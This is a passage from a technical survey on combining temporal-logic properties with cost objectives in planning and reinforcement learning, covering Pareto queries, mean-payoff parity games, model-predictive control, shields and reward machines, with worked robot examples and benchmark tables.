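The first part minimises expected energy, and `C` means the energy is added up over the whole run. The second part requires "always clear" to hold with probability at least 0.9. Storm, a similar tool, uses much the same notation. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, call this type of query a numerical query. An achievability query returns only yes or no, for example on whether any policy can reach probability 0.9 at an expected cost of 7. A Pareto query returns the whole range of possible trade-offs.

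### From a formula to a linear program

Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how to answer such questions for several LTL properties at once, each with its own required probability. Later work added expected costs. The method has five steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that reads the trace one step at a time. For "always clear", it needs two states, "clear so far" and "broken". It moves to "broken" the first time the robot gets too close to someone, and stays there.
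2. Combine the automaton with the MDP. Each state of this product is a pair, such as "robot in aisle 3, clear so far".
3. Find the product states that settle the matter. For "always clear" on a single trip, the target is "arrived, clear so far". For "always eventually recharge", the targets are groups of states in which the robot can stay for ever and keep returning to the charger. The probability that the formula holds is now the probability of reaching a target.
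4. Write a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints only add up variables multiplied by constants. It has one variable for each state and action, the expected number of times the robot takes that action in that state. For each state, expected departures must equal expected arrivals plus the probability of starting there.
5. Solve the program and read off the policy. If the robot is expected to take one action 3 times in a state and another action once, it should choose them there with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25.

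The warehouse example has two variables, y_safe and y_fast. The robot chooses a route once, so y_safe + y_fast = 1. The property requires y_safe + 0.8 × y_fast ≥ 0.9, and the program minimises 10 × y_safe + 4 × y_fast. The solution is y_safe = y_fast = 0.5, which is the coin toss.

Visit counts make the problem easy because the property and the objective are both simple sums of them. The expected cost is the sum of each count times the cost of its action. The probability of reaching a target is the expected number of arrivals, since a run never leaves a target and so arrives at most once. A count could be infinite if the robot might circle for ever, so Etessami and colleagues first remove the states from which it can't reach any target. They then prove that it is enough to consider policies that always keep some chance of reaching a target.

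Because the policy has to track the automaton's state, its behaviour can change once the automaton reaches "broken". From then on only the cost matters, so a robot that passes too close to someone early in a trip ignores clearance for the rest of it. As with speed limits, the remedy is a rule that counts the time spent in violation.

Some specifications need both memory and randomness. In one of Etessami and colleagues' examples, a system can keep returning to one place or leave for another and never come back, and the designers want some chance of each outcome. A policy without randomness produces only one outcome. A policy that tosses a coin at every visit will eventually leave, so it can't keep returning forever. To make both outcomes possible, the system has to toss the coin once and remember the result.

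### The trade-off between cost and probability

The Pareto front is the set of results that no policy can improve in one respect without making another worse. For the warehouse, it is a straight line between the two routes:

| Required probability | Trips on the safe route | Lowest expected cost | Lowest cost without randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 25% | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 7 | 10 |
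| 0.95 | 75% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 10 | 10 |

Each extra percentage point of probability requires 0.3 more units of energy. Designers may well choose a different threshold if they see this first.

A weighted sum can't express the same requirement. If the robot minimises its cost plus w times the probability of a violation, the safe route scores 10 and the fast route scores 4 + 0.2w. The fast route is optimal when w is below 30, and the safe route is optimal when w is above 30. At exactly 30, every mixture of the two ties, so no weight makes the mixture that just meets the 0.9 threshold the only optimum.

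One objection to randomising over safety is that the figure of 0.9 is an average over trips. On any trip that takes the fast route, the people in the warehouse face a 20% chance of a close pass, and telling them afterwards that the route was chosen at random would be a poor explanation. Designers who accept this objection can require a policy without randomness, and the last column shows how much this worsens the objective.

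The front isn't always a single straight line. Etessami and colleagues describe a system with two goals and three possible actions, which reach the goals with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). Choosing between the first two actions with equal probability gives (0.3, 0.4), which is worse on both goals than the third action, so the front bends outwards at the third action.

Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs in which the number of corners on the front grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states, even with only two goals, so no algorithm can always list them in polynomial time. They also show that an algorithm can approximate the front. For any small error ε, it can find a set of achievable results that comes within a factor of 1 + ε of every other achievable result, in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε.

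The length of the formula is potentially a worse problem. The method takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP but, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formulas. For scale, 2^(2ⁿ) passes four billion at n = 5. Checking a single LTL formula on an MDP is also doubly exponential in the worst case, so combining several requirements doesn't make the worst case worse. Typical formulas are also much smaller than the models they are checked against.

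### How large the models were

Linear programs for large MDPs use a lot of memory. Forejt and colleagues instead optimise a sequence of weighted sums of the objectives. In the warehouse, their algorithm would first optimise cost alone, which gives the fast route, and then probability alone, which gives the safe route. It would then choose the weights at which the two routes tie and look for a policy with a better weighted sum. No such policy exists, so the line segment between the two routes' values is the whole Pareto front.

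Each of these steps has a single objective, and value iteration can solve it by repeatedly updating each state's estimate from the estimates for the states that may follow. The weights only guide the search, and the required probability stays in the specification. To carry out a mixture, the agent picks one policy at random at the start and then follows it.

Forejt and colleagues added the algorithm to PRISM and compared it with an earlier implementation based on linear programming, on a 2.66 GHz PC with 8 GB of memory. These are some of their larger models:

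| Model | States | Objectives | Numerical query, linear program | Numerical query, value iteration | Pareto query, value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 61,017 | 2 | 144 s | 0.87 s | 1.06 s |
| Consensus protocol | 181,129 | 2 | Out of memory | 2.83 s | 3.44 s |
| Team formation | 907,993 | 2 | Out of memory | 5.66 s | 12.66 s |
| Team formation | 907,993 | 3 | Out of memory | 9.49 s | 141.76 s |
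| Task scheduler | 2,457,510 | 2 | Out of memory | 3,939 s | 5,362 s |

The task scheduler is the closest of these to a combined specification for a machine at work, although both of its parts, expected completion time and expected energy use, are objectives. The team-formation model combines a property with an objective by maximising both the probability of completing a task and the expected size of the team that completes it.

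The Pareto fronts had few corners in practice. The algorithm needed between 2 and 11 points to trace a front with two objectives and about 60 with three. Adding the third objective also made the Pareto query on the largest team-formation model take 11 times as long. These results are encouraging for a specification with one property and one objective, but the front for a rulebook the size of ScenicRules, which has 19 rules, would be far harder to plot or even to read.

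Value iteration also gives a weaker guarantee than a proof. PRISM stops when no estimate changes by more than one in a million, which doesn't guarantee that the estimates are within one in a million of the true values. Suppose a system succeeds with probability one in ten million at each step, fails with the same probability, and otherwise stays as it is. Its probability of eventually succeeding is one half. But the estimate of that probability starts at zero and first rises by only one in ten million, so PRISM would stop there and report almost zero. Forejt and colleagues found that a stricter stopping rule gave very similar results on their models, so such errors are probably rare.

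It is safer to produce a certificate that a separate, simpler program can check. The sum with the number 30 in it is a certificate for the warehouse, because anyone can use it to confirm that no policy costs less than 7. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) studies certificates for this type of query.

### Requiring the property on every run

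Even a probability of 1 depends on the probabilities in the model. Designers who don't trust those probabilities can treat the environment as an opponent who picks the outcomes, and look for a policy that works whatever the opponent does. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Marcin Jurdziński took this approach in 2005 when they introduced mean-payoff parity games.

"Parity" is a standard way of encoding temporal-logic properties. Each state has a whole-number rank, and a run satisfies the property if the highest rank it visits infinitely often is even. (Some papers use the lowest.) For "always eventually recharge", charging states have rank 2 and all others have rank 1. If the robot keeps recharging, the highest rank it visits infinitely often is 2, so the run satisfies the property. If it stops recharging, the highest is 1. Software can turn any LTL formula into this form by building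 an automaton and combining it with the model as before. "Mean payoff" is the long-run average cost per step.

*A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for solving mean-payoff parity games* (Daviaud, Jurdzinski and Lazic, 2018) defines the value of such a game as infinite if the agent can't guarantee the property, and otherwise as the lowest average cost the agent can guarantee while satisfying it. This gives the same order as a rulebook that puts the property above the objective.

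*Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) used these games to build better circuits. The main example is an arbiter, which shares a resource between clients. The LTL specification requires every request to receive a grant eventually and forbids simultaneous grants. A circuit that gives each client a turn, even when that client has not asked for one, would satisfy this specification. Designers could exclude such circuits with more formulas, but Bloem and colleagues prefer to add an objective. They argue that the extra formulas are easy to forget, hard to get right, and often leave a specification that no circuit can satisfy.

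The choice of objective matters a great deal. In one example, a client must receive a grant in the same step as its request or in the next. The table gives the average reward of three circuits under the worst possible sequence of requests.

| Circuit | Reward for each step without a grant | Reward for each step without an unnecessary grant |
|---|---|---|
| Always grants | 0 | 0 |
| Grants immediately on request | 0 | 1 |
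| Waits a step when it can | 1/2 | 1 |

If the client makes a request at every step, the waiting circuit needs only one grant for every two requests. The slower circuit therefore scores better under an objective that discourages all grants, which may not be what the designer wanted. Bloem and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for quick grants and ranking the rewards lexicographically.

### Visiting the charger ever more rarely

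Minimising an average cost can also lead a system to wait longer and longer before doing what it must "eventually" do. For example, a robot might have two states, working, which costs 1 per step, and charging, which costs 10 per step. The property is "always eventually recharge", and the objective is to minimise the long-run average cost.

If the robot charges once every k steps, its average cost is (k − 1 + 10)/k = 1 + 9/k, which is 1.9 for k = 10, 1.09 for k = 100 and 1.009 for k = 1,000. Charging less often always lowers the average, so no fixed schedule is optimal. A robot that never charges has an average cost of 1, but it violates the property.

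The robot can achieve both if it charges at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After 2ⁿ steps it has charged n times, so its average cost is 1 + 9n/2ⁿ. This is about 1.09 after 1,024 steps and 1.0002 after a million, and it approaches 1 as the run continues. The robot always charges again eventually, so the property holds. But it has to count ever longer gaps, which it can't do with finite memory.

Bloem and colleagues give the same example with grants in place of charging. They prove that a finite-memory policy can come as close as required to the best value in these games, so an engineer loses very little by using a fixed schedule. For a safety property such as "never collide", where there is nothing to postpone, the game has an optimal policy that needs no memory.

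A designer would surely reject the doubling schedule, although it is optimal for the specification as written. The usual fix is to add a deadline. If the robot must charge at least once every 100 steps, the best average is 1.09 and a counter up to 100 is enough. Bloem and colleagues object that a fixed deadline depends on details such as the length of a step and the number of clients, and they prefer to penalize waiting. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the designer must then weight or rank waiting against the other objectives.

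### Every run safe, and a low cost on average

In a mean-payoff parity game, the opponent tries to raise the cost as well as violate the property. This is too pessimistic if only the expected cost matters. In *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis*, Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016) therefore treat the environment as an opponent for the property but as probabilistic for the cost. The policy must satisfy the property on every possible run, and the aim is to minimize the expected average cost among such policies.

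This problem is harder, as one example shows. An agent can wait in one state at a cost of 1 per step, but the property requires it to keep visiting another kind of state. It can take an action that reaches such a state half the time, and the visit costs 10. It can also take a route that is certain to get there, but every step after that costs 10.

The gamble could in theory fail forever, so on every run the agent must be ready to give up and take the certain route. Suppose it gives up after 20 failures in a row. The chance of that is about one in a million in each round of attempts, but the rounds never end, so the agent will eventually give up, and its long-run average cost is 10. Any finite-memory policy has this problem, because it can only count failures up to a fixed limit.

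With infinite memory, the agent can allow 20 failures in one round, 21 in the next, then 22, and leave ever longer gaps between rounds. The chance that it ever gives up is at most 1/2²⁰ + 1/2²¹ + 1/2²² + …, which adds up to about two in a million. Its expected average cost is then about 1.00002. Allowing more failures in the first round brings this closer to 1, but no policy reaches 1. The expected average cost can therefore be ten times as high with finite memory here, whereas in the charging robot example the designer could make the loss as small as they wanted.

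The difficulty disappears if designers require the property only with probability 1, not on every run. An agent that keeps gambling succeeds infinitely often with probability 1, so it never needs the high-cost route. Almagor and colleagues note that the cost can then be computed in polynomial time. The stricter requirement is worthwhile only if the agent might face an endless series of failures, for example because the model is wrong to assume that the gamble works half the time.

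Almagor and colleagues apply their method to circuits that must satisfy an LTL formula while minimising average power use or the average number of sensors read. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) extends the range of specifications to those that combine a property that must hold on every run with several goals.

The hard requirement can also be a numerical limit. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) describes a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes whatever happens and wants the shortest expected journey. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than 60 in heavy traffic. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. The commuter can meet the limit with a shorter average than cycling by trying the train, then going home for the bicycle after three delays in a row. This plan takes at most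 58 minutes and averages about 37.45.

The warehouse robot may break its rule on one trip in ten in return for a lower cost, whereas the commuter rejects the car because a late arrival is possible, however unlikely. Bruyère and colleagues let the model include events with probability zero, so the guarantee also covers actions the designer thinks an opponent could take but has never seen.

A numerical limit on a long-run average leaves more room for correction than a temporal-logic property. If the average cost drifts too high, the agent can switch to a cautious policy until the average recovers, then go back to saving money. Almagor and colleagues point out that this strategy may fail for a parity property, because switching back and forth forever can itself violate the property.

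### How hard each combination is

The table compares the worst-case difficulty of these problems once the formula has become an automaton.

| What must hold | What the agent optimises | Difficulty | Memory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several LTL properties, each with a required probability | Probabilities | Polynomial in the model | Finite, with randomness | Etessami and colleagues |
| Parity property on every run | Worst-case average cost | NP and coNP | Infinite for the optimum, finite to come close | Bloem and colleagues and others |
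| Parity property on every run | Expected average cost | NP and coNP | Sometimes infinite even to come close | Almagor and colleagues |
| Limit on average cost on every run | Expected average cost | NP and coNP | Finite in their method, though infinite memory can do better | Bruyère and colleagues |
| Limit on journey time on every run | Expected journey time | Pseudo-polynomial, NP-hard | Finite | Bruyère and colleagues |

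*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) proves that deciding who wins a mean-payoff parity game is in both NP and coNP. This means that either answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, though finding the answer may still take a long time. Deciding who wins an ordinary parity game was already in the same class, so adding an average-payoff objective doesn't move the problem into a harder one. For LTL formulas, Almagor and colleagues find that synthesis remains doubly exponential when an objective is added.

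A pseudo-polynomial algorithm's running time can grow with the values of the numbers in the problem, not just with how many digits they have. Measuring the commute in seconds instead of minutes multiplies each duration by 60 and can make the algorithm 60 times slower or more.

Better algorithms have helped within these classes. For games with an "always eventually" property and an average cost, *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) reduces the best known bound on running time from n³mW to nmW, where n is the number of states, m the number of transitions and W the largest cost. With 1,000 states, the new bound is a million times smaller. These are worst-case bounds, so the gain on a typical problem could be much smaller.

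### Running totals inside a formula

Designers may also want to put the objective inside the formula, as a condition on a total or an average, for example "the battery never runs out" or "at every moment, at least 95% of the outputs so far have been correct". *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values* (Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2011) extends temporal logic with statements of the form Sum(v) ≥ c and Avg(v) ≥ c, where v is a variable, c is a constant, and the sum or average runs from the start of the trace to the current step.

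Adding either kind to LTL makes model checking undecidable. The proof uses counter machines, simple programs that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, and test for zero. A machine with two counters can imitate any computer program. A running total that can rise and fall works as a counter, and an LTL formula can require each test for zero to give the right result. An algorithm that could check all such formulas could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

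Boker and colleagues found two useful combinations that stay decidable. One is a logic that can state only that some run reaches a point with certain features, or that every run avoids such points. It can express the battery and 95% requirements. Adding an operator for "some run on which this always holds" makes the logic undecidable again, as the 2014 journal version also reports. The other combination is LTL with averages over the whole infinite run instead of averages so far.

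The two kinds of average lead to very different requirements. If at least 95% of the outputs so far must be correct at every moment, one mistake among the first 19 permanently violates the requirement, since 18 correct outputs out of 19 is 94.7%. A finite number of mistakes has no effect on an average over an infinite run, so a system could get its first million outputs wrong and still comply.

A plain cap on a total causes none of these problems. If jerk comes in whole units and the limit on total jerk is 20, the model needs a counter with 22 values, one for each total from 0 to 20 and one for "over 20". The total never falls, so the counter doesn't need to record how far it exceeds 20. Adding the counter makes the model up to 22 times larger, but the model remains finite and an ordinary LTL checker can handle it.

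### What a model of a neural network would need

Forejt and colleagues' largest model has about 2.5 million states. Seven variables with eight possible values each give 2.1 million. A model of two cars on a road needs at least two coordinates, a direction and a speed for each car. If each of these eight variables has ten possible values, the model has 100 million states. Computers have improved since 2012, but each additional variable multiplies the number of states.

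The size of a network matters less for verification than the number of possible inputs. If a network chooses actions in an MDP with a million states, and its choice depends only on the current state, a program can run it once in each state, record the choices and check the result, however many weights the network has. This is impossible when the input is a camera image, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 100 × 100 pixels. Agents based on language models have the same problem, because their state includes the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten fragments.

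Engineers can still prove properties of a smaller model that leaves the network out. For an agent that manages files, the model might record only whether the user has confirmed a deletion and whether the file still exists. If the surrounding software blocks every deletion before confirmation, engineers can treat the language model as the opponent in a game and prove that the agent never deletes a file before the user confirms, whatever the language model does. This proof needs no probabilities.

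An objective is harder to include in such a model. The expected number of needless confirmation requests depends on how often the language model makes them, so someone has to estimate that frequency from data or use a learning method that doesn't need such a model.

Errors in such estimates matter most for an optimal policy, because it usually meets its threshold exactly. If the warehouse robot's fast route really satisfies the property with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, the coin toss achieves only 0.85, below the required 0.9. To reach 0.9, the robot would have to take the safe route on two trips out of three, at an expected cost of 8.

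## How are policies trained or controlled to satisfy both?

The calculations in the previous section need a complete model and time to solve it in advance. A controller on a moving machine has to decide within a fraction of a second, and a learning agent may know about its surroundings only from the results of its own actions. Methods for these cases differ mainly in how they use the formula, which can limit the plans a controller may choose, block individual actions, take priority over the reward, or generate the reward.

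### Planning again at every step

In model-predictive control, a controller observes the current state, plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action of the plan, and repeats. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) adds an STL formula to this loop. The controller picks the plan with the lowest cost among those that satisfy the formula. The paper applies this method to heating and ventilating a building and to regulating a small electricity grid.

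The optimisation software accepts only inequalities, so they translate the formula into them. Each condition gets a variable z at each time step, which must be 0 or 1. If μ is the margin by which the condition holds, M is a large number and ε is a small one, the constraints are

μ ≤ Mz − ε and −μ ≤ M(1 − z) − ε

For rule c, μ is the clearance minus 1 m. Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. At a clearance of 1.5 m, μ is 0.5, and the first constraint rules out z = 0 because 0.5 is more than −0.01. At 0.4 m, μ is −0.6, and the second constraint rules out z = 1 because 0.6 is more than −0.01. So z is 1 when the car is keeping its distance and 0 when it isn't. Further inequalities combine these variables so that "always" gets the value 1 only if every step in its interval does, and "eventually" gets it if at least one step does. A final constraint sets the variable for the whole formula to 1.

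Problems of this kind are NP-hard in general. If the formula uses only "and" and "always" over linear conditions, each condition must hold at every step, so no whole-number variables are needed. The solver then needs only polynomial time, provided the rest of the problem is convex. Keeping clear of a vehicle usually doesn't qualify, because the formula needs an "or" to let the car pass on the left or on the right.

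Solvers typically begin by letting each z take any value between 0 and 1, and use the result to discard options. With M = 100, a clearance of 0.4 m allows z = 0.99, so the violation barely affects this first pass. *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic* (Kurtz and Lin, 2021) presents a larger set of inequalities that leaves less room for such fractional values. In simulations of a robot on a grid, it reduced computing times by up to several orders of magnitude.

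Raman and colleagues also offer an encoding that computes the formula's robustness instead of a yes-or-no answer, but it can be much slower. One of their test formulas requires a signal to cross a threshold and two others to follow shortly afterwards, within a 30-step plan. The solver took 0.22 seconds with the yes-or-no encoding and 239 seconds with the robustness encoding, which is too long for a controller that replans at every step.

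The slower encoding lets the designer accept a slightly negative robustness when no plan satisfies the formula, so the controller still has a plan. But this can lead the controller to select the wrong manoeuvre. On the wet road, B (which swerves out of its lane) and C (which passes too close to the stalled vehicle) both have a robustness of −0.6 on "c and l". If the designer allows anything above −0.7, both are acceptable, and a controller that minimises jerk selects C. A planner that minimises violations in order of priority, like the one Halder and colleagues built, avoids this problem.

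Raman and colleagues prove that if the controller finds a plan at every step, the whole run satisfies "always φ", where φ is a formula with bounded intervals. They assume the controller can predict outside disturbances exactly over the length of each plan.

The condition that a satisfying plan exists is also a serious limitation. The minimum length of a plan depends on the intervals in the formula, and "always keep 1 m away" has no long intervals, so it allows a short plan. A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 4.5 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If it plans only one second ahead, it first detects a conflict when the obstacle is about 15 m away, which is too close to stop in time, and soon afterwards no plan satisfies the formula.

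### Blocking unsafe actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, deal with late braking by working out beforehand which states are already too late. Their shield is a program that sits between a learning agent and its environment and blocks unsafe actions, while the agent maximises its reward with the actions that remain. Engineers build it in four steps:

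1. They translate the safety formula into an automaton.
2. They write a coarse model of the environment, which lists what might happen after each action but needs no probabilities.
3. They treat the environment as an opponent and compute the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the opponent does.
4. At each step, the shield allows only the actions that are certain to keep the agent in that set.

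One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Up to 1 litre per second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The objective is to use little energy, but nobody knows in advance how energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn this.

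The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so a tank at 94 could reach 100. The 93-litre limit is derived from the formula and the flow rates when the shield is constructed, rather than written into the specification.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. With replacement, the designer also has to decide whether the agent receives a penalty for its rejected choice or the reward that the replacement action earned. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions.

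The formula holds during and after training, however badly the agent has learnt, provided the coarse model covers everything the real environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the coarse model. Learning algorithms that converge in an ordinary MDP still converge with a shield, as long as the agent can observe the shield's state.

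Shielded agents converge to the best policy the shield allows, which may not be the best safe policy. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 95 litres is harmless, but the shield still blocks it. With a more precise model, the agent would lose less reward, but engineers would have more work to do.

Shields of this kind enforce only safety properties, such as "never overflow", whose violation can always be detected in a finite part of a run. They can't enforce "eventually recharge" unless the designer adds a deadline. The agent must also start in a state from which it can stay safe whatever the environment does. If the model lets other drivers do anything, they can always hit the car, so no state is safe.

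A probabilistic shield blocks an action only if its probability of leading to a violation exceeds a threshold. The risks it allows at each step can add up. If every decision carries an independent 0.1% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 decisions is about 63%.

In the 2017 experiments, a simulated car learnt to drive round a block with a shield that took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, whereas an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learnt faster in most of the tests, probably because they wasted less time on failures. In a submarine game, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's score. In one grid world, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions didn't reach the maximum reward, although the shielded agent and an unshielded one with an ordinary penalty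 did.

### When a bonus isn't enough

Designers who lack the model needed to build a shield may instead give the agent a bonus reward for satisfying the formula. Whether this works depends on the size of the bonus and the discount factor, sometimes in surprising ways.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends sorting parcels. The formula `F at_dock` requires it to eventually reach its dock, where it shuts down. Getting there takes ten steps with no reward, followed by a bonus B on arrival. If the robot sorts forever, its discounted return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). If it leaves now, its return is γ¹⁰B. So it docks only if B is greater than 1/((1 − γ)γ¹⁰).

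| Discount factor γ | Return from sorting for ever | Return from docking now, bonus of 100 | Bonus needed to make docking better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 2,048 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34.9 | 28.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90.4 | 110.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99.0 | 1,010 |

With a bonus of 100, the robot docks at a discount factor of 0.9 but never at 0.5, 0.99 or 0.999. At 0.5, the bonus is too far in the future to matter. At 0.99 and 0.999, the parcels the robot could still sort outweigh the bonus. Raising the factor from 0.9 to 0.99 to make the robot plan further ahead therefore makes it violate the formula. If the objective is average reward per step instead of discounted return, no one-off bonus is large enough to make the robot dock, because the bonus's effect on the average shrinks to zero over time.

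A bonus of a million would work for every row of the table. But the agent has to estimate returns from experience, and a 1% error on a million is 10,000, far more than sorting is worth even at a discount factor of 0.999. The agent would then have trouble telling good sorting from bad.

### The formula first and the cost second

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, look for the policies most likely to satisfy an LTL formula, then pick the one with the lowest cost. Their method does not use the bonus.

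They illustrate the trouble with using costs alone by sending a packet between two computers. On one route, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on. On the other, a hacker steals the packet with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone. The formula requires the packet to stay safe, so only the second route has a chance of satisfying it. Let R be the recurring cost once the packet has arrived and S the recurring cost once it has been stolen. The average cost is R on the first route and pS + (1 − p)R on the second. The second is lower only if R is greater than S, so to favour the second route the designer would have to penalise delivery more than theft.

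This is a good argument against careless cost functions, but not against cost functions in general. The problem arises because the two costs don't distinguish read packets from unread ones. A designer could record whether someone has read the packet and make the cost at every later step depend on it. An automaton for the formula keeps such a record.

Voloshin and colleagues work with the product of the MDP and the automaton, as in the previous section, but they must estimate the transition probabilities from samples. The algorithm finds groups of states in which the agent can stay forever while revisiting an accepting state, and removes any action that risks leaving them. It then finds a low-cost policy inside each group and a low-cost route into one of them, and joins the two. It aims to minimise the cost of the route plus λ times the long-run average cost, where the designer chooses λ.

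In one of their examples, an agent inside such a group can follow a loop that has a cost of 4 per step but never visits the accepting state, or take a higher-cost detour that does. If the agent chooses each equally often, the cost is about 5 per step. If it takes the detour on only one round in a thousand, chosen at random, the cost is just above 4 and the formula still holds with probability 1. Like the robot that charges ever more rarely, this agent satisfies the formula in a way few designers would have intended.

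If the sorting robot puts docking first and reward second, it can always earn a little more by sorting for one more step before it leaves, so there is no best policy. Voloshin and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every step has a positive cost, which gives the agent a reason to finish.

The algorithm's policy should, with high probability, be close to the best one in both its probability of satisfying the property and its cost. This requires a simulator that can start from any state and try any action. The designer must also know a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, because without one, even unlimited data isn't enough to verify an LTL formula. Putting probability strictly first can also raise the cost. In the previous section's warehouse, the robot would take the safe route on every trip, at a cost of 10, even if the fast route satisfied the property with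 probability 0.999. Requiring only a set probability, such as 0.9, leaves more room to lower the cost.

Other methods learn without building a model. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) convert omega-regular properties, a class that includes everything LTL can express, into the problem of reaching a target, which standard learning algorithms can handle. Each time a run passes an accepting point of the automaton, there is a small probability that it ends with a reward of 1. If that probability is 0.01, a robot that keeps returning to recharge for ever is certain to receive the reward, whereas one that recharges five times and stops has about a 5% chance of receiving it.

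A robot that recharges 300 times and then stops receives the payment with a probability of about 95%, so the ending probability must be small enough to distinguish this robot from one that recharges forever, but large enough for payments to arrive during training. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) criticises existing methods on both counts, writing that it is unclear how to choose the settings their guarantees depend on and that the methods need too many samples to be practical.

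Hahn, Perez and colleagues later extended model-free learning to several omega-regular properties in lexicographic order. Their method handles ranked properties but not a separate objective function. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) addresses properties together with a long-run average reward, which avoids the risk of choosing an unsuitable discount factor.

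In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) give the agent a belief about each transition probability, which it updates as it acts. If a robot has slipped on 2 of 8 attempts, it plans with a range of plausible slip rates around a quarter. The agent searches a tree of possible futures and abandons any branch in which the temporal-logic formula has become impossible to satisfy. Hau and Abate report higher satisfaction and better sample efficiency than model-free methods, and fewer violations during training. But the agent maximises only the probability of satisfying the formula, so the method doesn't yet handle a second objective.

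### Machines that pay out reward

Sometimes the reward has to depend on what happened earlier. Voloshin and colleagues describe a robot that must walk back and forth between an office and a coffee room forever. If the reward is 1 for every step in the office, the robot stays there. It should receive a reward in the office only if it has visited the coffee room since its last reward.

A reward machine keeps track of this. Like Adalat and Belardinelli's reward monitors, it is a small state machine, and it gives a reward on each transition. The coffee robot's machine needs only two states, "fetch" and "deliver". Entering the coffee room moves the machine from "fetch" to "deliver", and entering the office moves it back and gives a reward of 1. The agent observes both its surroundings and the machine's state, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) notes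 that, for discounted rewards, the best policy needs no memory beyond the machine's current state.

Reward machines can also represent some properties that rewards based only on the current state and action can't. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that for some omega-regular properties, no such reward gives an equivalent average-reward problem, and uses reward machines instead.

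The learning guarantee covers only the reward, though, so the designer has to make sure that the reward matches the property. Suppose the two rooms are five steps apart, and the designer subtracts 0.12 per step for the energy used in walking. A round trip now brings a penalty of 1.2 and a reward of 1, so a robot that starts in the office stays there. Adding the energy objective to the machine has brought back the problem with the bonus.

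*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) addresses this by combining a reward machine with an omega-regular condition. The reward machine assigns rewards for the objective, and the condition requires the property to hold however small those rewards are. The learning algorithm finds near-optimal policies, which may be the best a designer can get, since the charging robot described earlier had no optimal policy with finite memory.

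*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) extends what a reward machine can respond to by using STL formulas as events. Computing robustness normally requires a complete trace, so the method maintains lower and upper bounds on it during the run. For example, if a car must keep a gap of at least 5 m for 10 seconds and the smallest gap in the first 4 seconds is 7 m, the final robustness can't exceed 2, because the minimum gap can't rise, but it could still be much lower. If the upper bound falls below zero, a violation is certain and the machine can react immediately.

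Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' framework runs several machines side by side and takes a weighted sum of their rewards. One machine could follow the task while another rewards comfort. This makes combined specifications easy to write, and the events are easier to read than one large automaton. However, because the rewards are summed, a large gain on one machine can still outweigh a failure on another. They apply the framework to a grid world, pole balancing and motorway driving.

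*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) changes how designers define the basic statements inside the formula. Designers normally have to write code that decides when a statement such as "holding the right box" is true. With this paper's logic, they can write in the formula itself that the robot is within a certain distance of a point and that the box has the ID H123 and weighs less than 10. A general-purpose solver then checks whether these conditions hold. Designers can reuse the same set-up for a new task by changing the formula.

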